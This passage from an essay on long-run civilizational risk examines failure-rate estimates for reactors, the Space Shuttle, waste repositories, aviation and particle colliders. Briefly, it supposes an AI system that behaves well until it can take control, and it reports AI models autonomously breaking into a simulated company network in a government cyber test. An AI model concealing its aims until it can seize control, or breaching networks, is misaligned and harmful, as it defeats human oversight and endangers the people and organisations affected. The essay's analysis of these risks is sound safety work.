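These rates are about two to ten times the 1975 estimate. The gap is far wider for newer designs, whose makers have calculated core-damage rates of 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for Areva's EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Raju concludes that the industry's calculations can't be right, even if safety standards have improved exponentially. But all the accidents happened in older designs, so the record is better evidence against the method of calculating risk than against any particular new reactor.

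In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered critics who had made such comparisons after Fukushima. One of its commissioners thought, with some justification, that simple worldwide averages were an oversimplification. Rose and Sweeting's count includes only one American accident, in 3,731 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time, so the American record alone doesn't refute the 1975 study.

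Benjamin and colleagues think the study was roughly right about the dangers it included. They attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, a fault led to a core melt because the control room had poor instruments, and the operators at Chernobyl made errors of a kind no risk analysis then covered. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction, but a single accident is very weak evidence.

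Reactor operators seem to have learned something from smaller incidents. In one list that Rose and Sweeting analysed, the yearly chance of an incident or accident at a reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, but a second list showed no clear improvement. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) also found an early decline, after which the rate levelled off at 0.2–0.3%. The industry has added roughly 5,000 reactor-years since 2011 without another major accident. If the rate were one major accident per 3,700 reactor-years, there would still be about a one in four chance of going that long without one.

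### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director gave the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000.

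NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger on the 25th and Columbia on the 113th. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. The chance would have been 1 in 11,000 if the risk had matched the director's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per flight, and 39% if it had matched the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at earlier dates, and Benjamin and colleagues give its result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report reposted on collectSPACE gives similar figures from a NASA study, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. At those rates, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. By the rule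 of three, 24 successes show only that the risk is below about 1 in 8.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk. Most of the rest came from two problems whose importance became clear only after the accidents: hot gas leaking past the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the wing.

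Rockets generally fail more often at first than risk assessments predict. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that the assessments usually describe a mature rocket, whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed. In the programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the risk typically halved in about 40 flights. But Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after major events such as the two accidents.

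### Waste repositories

Safety estimates for nuclear waste repositories cover far longer periods, so nobody can yet compare most of them with results. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a 10,000-year limit on radiation doses from a planned repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. A federal court rejected that cut-off in 2004, because the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the highest doses might come much later. In 2008 the agency extended the standard to a million years.

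To show that the design met the standard, the Department of Energy listed the features, events and processes that might affect the site, from corrosion to volcanic eruptions. It dropped any with less than a 1 in 100 million chance per year, as the rules required, simulated the rest many times with different assumptions, and compared the average dose with the limit. That cut-off may be sensible for a single waste site, but an event just below it has about a 1% chance of happening in a million years. Ten such events, if each were fatal, would use up a civilization's whole risk budget for that period. The government abandoned Yucca Mountain in 2010, before regulators had decided whether to license it.

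Finland has gone furthest in disposing of spent reactor fuel. According to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026), the government gave the company Posiva a licence on 22 October to operate the Onkalo repository, which is meant to isolate the fuel for at least 100,000 years. Posiva will seal the fuel in about 3,300 copper canisters, pack clay around them and leave them more than 400 metres down in rock that is 1.9 billion years old. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the project by the time the regulator approved the plan in August.

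Onkalo holds no spent fuel yet. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator still has to inspect the facility before it can open, and that Posiva has given no detailed schedule. Disposal should continue until the 2120s, when Posiva will fill in and close the tunnels and the state will take responsibility for the fuel. Posiva also has to submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years, so Finland expects to learn things by then that could change the 100,000-year estimate.

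The United States buries plutonium-contaminated waste in a salt formation at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which has a safety case for 10,000 years. In February 2014, less than 15 years after the plant opened, a waste drum burst underground. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with wheat-based cat litter instead of mineral litter, and it reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. A small amount of radioactive material reached the surface, about 20 workers absorbed traces of it, and the plant stopped burying waste for almost three years.

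The 10,000-year calculation is mainly about what happens after people have filled and sealed the mine, so the accident doesn't refute it. But the calculation assumes that the drums contain what they are supposed to, and an ordinary mistake at another site was enough to make that assumption false. A repository is safe from operating errors once people close it, but a civilization will always be exposed to them because people or machines will always be running it.

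### Commercial aviation

Commercial aviation is the best example of a complex system that people have made extremely safe while operating it. The International Air Transport Association (IATA 2026) counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. It counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, two more than the five-year average. The count leaves out private jets, test flights and aircraft under 5.7 tonnes.

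The improvement over a longer period is much larger. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, puts the risk of death from flying at 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about 39 times lower. One flight in 5.6 million now has a fatal accident. If a civilization had the same chance of failing each century, it would have a 99.8% chance of lasting a million years.

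Commercial aviation became safer partly by studying accidents that most people survived. Of the 51 accidents IATA counted in 2025, 43 killed nobody. The most common were tail strikes, landing-gear problems, aircraft running off the runway and damage on the ground. An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, requires countries to investigate accidents, and manufacturers and airlines can then correct the same fault in every similar aircraft.

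Aviation also learned to share reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The US government then required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and in 1976 NASA began running a confidential system for reporting near misses.

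Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts also made flying safer, so investigation doesn't explain all of the improvement. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019–2023 as the treaty requires. The share was lowest in Africa, at 19%, and African airlines had the highest accident rate in 2025. But the share was highest, at 81%, in the former Soviet states that IATA groups as a region, and their airlines' accident rate was about twice the world average.

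### Learning from near misses

After an air crash, investigators can study the wreckage and engineers can change thousands of other aircraft. Civilization couldn't learn from human extinction this way, because nobody would be left to investigate and there would be no other civilization to protect.

A civilization can learn from smaller disasters and near misses instead of fatal ones only if they have the same causes. Suppose 90% of its risk comes from dangers that always give a survivable warning first, and people respond perfectly to every warning. Learning can then reduce the total risk at most tenfold, because the other 10% remains. Reducing the risk from 1% per century to 1 in 100,000 this way would require 99.9% of it to come from dangers that give such a warning. A mild pandemic can reveal problems with hospitals and vaccine supplies that would matter in a worse one. An AI system that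 behaved well until it was able to take control might give no warning at all.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's boosters on several flights before Challenger's last. On one flight it had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which tests showed the seal would fail, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that engineers had designed the seals not to erode, so any erosion meant something was happening that nobody understood. NASA had the warnings it needed, but treated the flights that survived the damage as evidence that the next one would be safe.

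### Why risk can rise with age

Fixing faults makes a system safer over time, but wear and other changes can make it more dangerous. Nine days before the drum burst in New Mexico, a 29-year-old truck caught fire in the same mine, and investigators partly blamed poor maintenance. Spare parts can also become hard to find. The shuttle's computers were about 15 years old when Feynman examined them, and few manufacturers could still make their type of memory reliably.

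An organization can lose the knowledge it needs to maintain its own equipment. When the United States refurbished some of its nuclear warheads in the 2000s, it needed more of a secret material called Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office found that the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make it, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. Replacing a material can also introduce new problems. To comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then hit the shuttle, and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

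Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. NASA originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it would allow an engine to fly. When turbine blades began to crack, it let blades run for as long as the earliest recorded crack had taken to appear. Finally it stopped counting cracks as failures, and by the new definition no engine had failed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of change the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the people who approved Challenger's launch did not knowingly break rules. They came to see each departure from the design that did no harm as normal, and judged the next one against it. NASA later came to accept foam strikes in much the same way, until one destroyed Columbia in 2003.

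A very slow rise in risk could be enough to end a civilization. Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 10 million per century. If it stayed there, the civilization would have a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years. If it instead grew by a thousandth of its value each century, that chance would fall to about 11%. The risk would take about 69,000 years to double, and nobody could detect the change from one century to the next.

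Safety standards don't always slip. Feynman found no sign of it in the shuttle's software, where a separate team tested each new version as a suspicious customer would and treated any error it found as very serious. But a good safety record can make the work behind it look unnecessary, and some managers wanted to cut the tests because the software had become so reliable.

### Would automated maintenance help?

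People who expect advanced AI to run very long-lived institutions have an answer to each of these problems. Machines could replace parts before they wore out and manufacture obsolete ones from stored designs. AI workers would not retire, and an institution could keep copies that retained all their skills. To stop standards from slipping, it could restore an original AI inspector and ask whether the latest engine would have passed on the first day. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposal to reset AI systems to a tested version would allow this, provided the inspector examined the engine itself rather than accepting earlier inspectors' records.

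Automation would probably deal well with wear and lost knowledge. Slipping standards are harder to prevent. NASA still had its original engine rules on paper, but Feynman concluded that managers had relaxed their standards because engineers could not meet them and keep to the launch schedule. A restored inspector would have objected, but managers could have overruled the objection, as they did when several of the booster manufacturer's engineers objected the night before Challenger's last launch.

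A dominant institution with no rivals would have less reason to hurry and could refuse to let anyone overrule its inspectors. But it would then depend on the original standards being right. An inspector restored to the first day's standards would still have approved Challenger's seals, back when nobody knew that the risk of losing the shuttle was about 1 in 12.

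## Unknown dangers and errors in the safety argument

Nobody can test a civilization's safeguards for millions of years, so any claim that its long-run risk is very low must rest on an argument. The argument may contain a mistake, as NASA's early risk figures for the shuttle did, or it may leave out a danger that nobody has thought of. A single mistake affects long-run survival very differently from new dangers that keep arising.

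### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. A catastrophe has to happen either in a world where the argument is sound or in one where it is flawed, so the probabilities of the two cases add up to the total:

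P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "if", so P(X | A) is the risk if the argument is sound. A safety report normally gives only this part of the formula.

Suppose an argument puts a civilization's risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100 million per century, but has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1% per century. The possible flaw adds 0.1% of 1%, or 1 in 100,000, to the roughly 1 in 100 million risk from the case where the argument is sound. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. A better calculation that put the risk at 1 in 100 billion would hardly change the total.

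A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic for most research. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers, but a statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues put the rate at 0.1–1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers also escape retraction. Serious flaws may be less common in physics than in medicine, though nobody has good figures for risk assessments in either field.

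A safety argument can be wrong in its calculation, its model or its underlying theory. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but used a model that left out the contribution of lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

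Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises a calculated risk as low as 1 in 100 million. A mistake could mean that the true risk is even lower, but almost any other figure would be higher.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. titotal warns against treating ignorance as a reason for a high number. The warning imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, out of humility, gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Finding a flaw in a safety argument removes a reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't make one likely. The estimate should return to whatever seemed reasonable without the argument. If that were one in a million instead of 1%, the total risk in the example would be only about 10% above the calculated risk.

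### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York state and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Some people feared that collisions in RHIC might create "strange matter", a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe. If those collisions produced dangerous particles, forming stars would absorb some of them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. A 1999 analysis used this reasoning, in about 30 steps, to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the argument would be about 0.3%.

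The safety case for RHIC was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for observer selection. Experts missed this mistake until Tegmark and Bostrom pointed it out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, at less than one in a trillion per year.

For the LHC, the main worry was that it might create black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to worry:

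- Several theories predict that such small black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth, so its survival would be evidence that they are harmless.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

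Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But all three depend on current physics, so a single deep error there could undermine them together.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low. Even with a one in a million chance that all the arguments were wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if they were, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁵. That is 10²⁵ times Mangano's figure, though still extremely low.

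Whether 10⁻¹⁵ is about right depends on how large the risk would be if the safety arguments were flawed, and Ord and colleagues thought the safety report didn't address this adequately. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They said nobody had given a substantial reason to think it was that low, though they didn't claim it was higher.

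### Doubt about a fixed fact

The laws of physics determine whether these collisions can destroy the Earth, and those laws stay the same from year to year. If the safety argument is sound in the collider's first year, it is also sound in the hundredth. Adding a separate chance of error for each year of operation would therefore count the same possible mistake many times.

The same is true of the civilization with a calculated risk of 1 in 100 million per century. Suppose its safety argument is either sound for good or flawed from the start. If the argument is flawed, the 1% risk will almost certainly destroy the civilization within a million years. The chance of surviving is therefore 99.9% of what a sound argument would give:

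| Period | Argument certainly sound | 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed | Risk of 1 in 100,000 in every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.89% | 90.5% |
| 1 billion years | 90.5% | 90.4% | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ |

The last two columns have practically the same risk in the first century, but over a billion years they lead to completely different futures.

The danger from a flaw in the safety argument over one century depends on both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one. Over a million years, it depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw, because a risk of 1% per century and a risk of 0.1% per century would both almost certainly cause a catastrophe in that time.

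Few arguments would cover a million years, because new technology changes the conditions they describe. Suppose instead that a civilization needs a new safety argument every century, that each has an independent 0.1% chance of being flawed, and that a flaw causes a 1% risk in that century only. The risk of 1 in 100,000 then recurs every century, and the chance of lasting a million years is about 90%. If each flaw instead added a permanent 1% risk per century, for example because people kept using a technology they wrongly thought was safe, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000.

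### New dangers

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum essay about his idea, describes white balls as technologies that greatly help people and a black ball as one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition" of little preventive policing, weak global governance and people with many different motives. *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*, an online summary, describes one type of vulnerability, "easy nukes", as a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few people who wanted to do enormous harm could devastate civilization.

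A simple model shows what this would mean for survival. Let λₜ be the expected number of dangerous discoveries in century t, and qₜ the chance that each one is fatal. If discoveries arrive at random and independently of one another, the chance that none is ever fatal is

exp(−(λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + λ₃q₃ + …)).

The sum in the exponent is the expected number of fatal discoveries. Civilization has some chance of lasting forever only if that number is finite, which restates the earlier condition on cumulative hazard. For a 90% chance of surviving, the expected number can't exceed 0.105.

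| Dangerous discoveries over a million years | Chance that each is fatal | Expected fatal discoveries | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per century | 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| One per century | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 in total | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| One in the first century, with the rate halving every thousand years | 1% | 0.15 | 86% |

In the third case, whether civilization makes the 100 discoveries in a thousand years or over the whole million matters only if the speed affects how well it handles them.

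In the model, each discovery is a transition that people either survive or don't. Many technologies also leave a lasting danger, as nuclear weapons did. Suppose every century adds one danger with a permanent risk of 1 in 100 million per century. The first one alone would leave civilization a 99.99% chance of lasting a million years. With a new one every century, the risk per century keeps rising, and the chance falls to about 61%. To survive much longer than that, a civilization would have to eliminate old dangers as well as survive new ones.

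### Whether the list of dangers ever closes

Technology can't keep creating new dangers if there is no more technology to discover. A civilization that had developed nearly everything physics allows would have reached what philosophers call technological maturity, and the expected number of fatal discoveries would stop growing. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes that such a civilization would be stable and that only the path to maturity is dangerous.

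This is a good reason to think the sum might be finite, since people can't invent fundamentally new weapons forever if physical limits allow only a finite number of kinds. But people may be very far from reaching that limit. Even with a complete theory of physics, we would not have a list of everything that could be built. A short protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far more than any civilization could test, and a few of them might be useful in a weapon.

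A civilization would also find it hard to tell whether it had made every dangerous discovery. A thousand years without one could mean that no more exist, that the remaining ones are hard to find, or that people have stopped looking. Physicists in Kelvin's time had no sign that their theories were missing a source of energy. By the rule of three, a civilization that relied only on its record would need 300,000 centuries without a fatal discovery to be 95% confident that the rate of such discoveries was below 1 in 100,000 per century.

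But a civilization does not need to be certain that no dangerous discoveries remain. Whether any remain is a fixed fact about the world, so doubt about it doesn't compound over time. A civilization with good grounds for 95% confidence would lose at most 5% of its chance of survival, however long the future was. That confidence would need a theoretical basis, such as a proof that no device of a certain kind could release enough energy to do serious harm.

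Completing the list of dangers also doesn't remove the ones already on it. A technologically mature civilization would have every possible weapon, and someone could misuse one at any time. Bostrom's own classification of existential risks includes "subsequent ruination", in which a civilization reaches technological maturity and then loses everything. Maturity can stop the risk from growing, but the civilization still has to keep the remaining risk extremely low.

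### Estimating dangers nobody has seen

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N observations include N₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

N₁/N.

A naturalist who has caught 1,000 butterflies, 30 of them from species caught only once, should expect about a 3% chance that the next one will be a new species. If we pick one of the 1,000 at random, there is a 3% chance that its species is missing from the other 999, because this is true only of those 30. Nearly the same reasoning applies to the next butterfly, which we compare with 1,000 others instead of 999.

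The Good–Turing method assumes that all observations come from the same population and that each kind's chance of appearing stays the same. This is roughly true of butterflies in one wood in one summer, but not of inventions. Each technology is first invented only once, so N₁ equals N, and the formula gives a probability of 1 that the next invention will be new, which is correct but gives no information about the danger.

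Counting disasters or near misses avoids this problem but makes the answer depend on how people sort them. Suppose a historian lists 50 near misses. If the categories are broad, such as "nuclear false alarm" and "laboratory leak", perhaps only two categories appear once, and the estimated chance that the next near miss is of a new kind is 4%. If the historian sorts the same events by exact cause, 40 categories might appear once, and the estimate would be 80%. Neither number measures how likely a new kind of event is to be fatal, and the list can't contain a fatal event.

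The method can be extended to predict how many new kinds a further sample will contain, but the usual extension becomes unreliable once that sample is larger than the first. A million years is about 200 times as long as recorded history.

Estimates of unforeseen risk are mostly personal judgements. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30 over the next century, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. He gave a separate figure of 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers that he did not estimate individually. If the unforeseen risk stayed at 1 in 30 per century and every other danger disappeared, civilization would have a 71% chance of surviving ten centuries, but only about a 1 in 10¹⁴⁷ chance of lasting a million years. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving forever would be about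 71%.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that readers could anchor too strongly on his numbers. This effect can be large. In a survey that titotal discusses, American college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. When researchers first gave people from the same group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. If the way a question is asked can change the answer 750,000-fold, nobody should rely heavily on a figure for dangers that no one can describe. But leaving those dangers out would amount to estimating their risk at zero, which is harder to defend than 1 in 30.

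### A test network that stopped being secure

Even sound evidence of safety can go out of date when the danger changes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The institute then built a much harder test, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the test took five months to design, build and secure, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break in.

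On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had succeeded without human help in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

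The conditions favoured the attackers. The models' cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result doesn't show that the public version could break into any real company, and a hacked company network would not be an existential catastrophe.

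But the network's record against GPT-5.6 Sol was evidence of its security only against attackers of that ability. A thousand more failed attempts by the same model would have made the network look more secure without showing whether it could withstand that model's successors. A civilization that relied on safeguards like this would have to test them again whenever a more capable model appeared, preferably before anyone else could use it.

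### Detecting new dangers in time

A civilization might survive dangers it didn't foresee if it can notice them and respond before they do irreversible damage. People deal with most new diseases and software flaws this way. AI could make both detection and response much faster.

The more often new dangers appear, the faster the response has to be. If one appears per century, a 90% chance of lasting a million years requires that no more than about 1 in 100,000 be too fast for the response to stop. If ten appear per century, the limit is about 1 in a million.

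Suppose a danger takes a time D on average to become unstoppable and the response takes a time R on average, and each has a constant chance of finishing at any moment. The chance that the danger finishes first is

R/(R + D).

To keep the chance of failing to stop a danger in time below 1 in 100,000, people have to respond about 100,000 times faster, on average, than dangers become unstoppable. If dangers took an average of one year to become unstoppable, people would have to detect and stop them in about five minutes.

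That requirement is so strict because the model allows some dangers to become unstoppable almost immediately. If every danger took at least a year and every response took at most six months, civilization would always respond in time. Average speeds therefore matter much less than the fastest danger and the slowest response. An engineered virus that spread worldwide within weeks, before causing symptoms, could defeat a system that usually produced vaccines in time.

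Recent experience with cyberattacks shows that faster detection isn't enough. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates, and officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC's head said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but warned that attackers could also exploit long-neglected flaws on a once unimaginable scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

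Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, all the weaknesses involved were of kinds that defenders already knew about but many organizations had not dealt with. Companies can usually recover from such attacks and do better next time, but a defence against an existential danger would have to reach everyone who needed it on the first attempt.

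The approach also requires a warning that people can recognize. Hostile AI might give no warning, and vacuum decay certainly wouldn't. With "easy nukes", the first sign might be a destroyed city, and many people could already have the means to destroy more. In such cases, a civilization has to prevent the first attempt, which still requires anticipating the danger.

Dangers that arrive without enough warning would matter even if they were a small share of the total. Suppose one new danger appears each century, 99% of them leave enough time to respond, and people deal with all of those perfectly. Over a million years, about 100 would still arrive without enough warning. For civilization to have a 90% chance of surviving all 100, each could have at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal.
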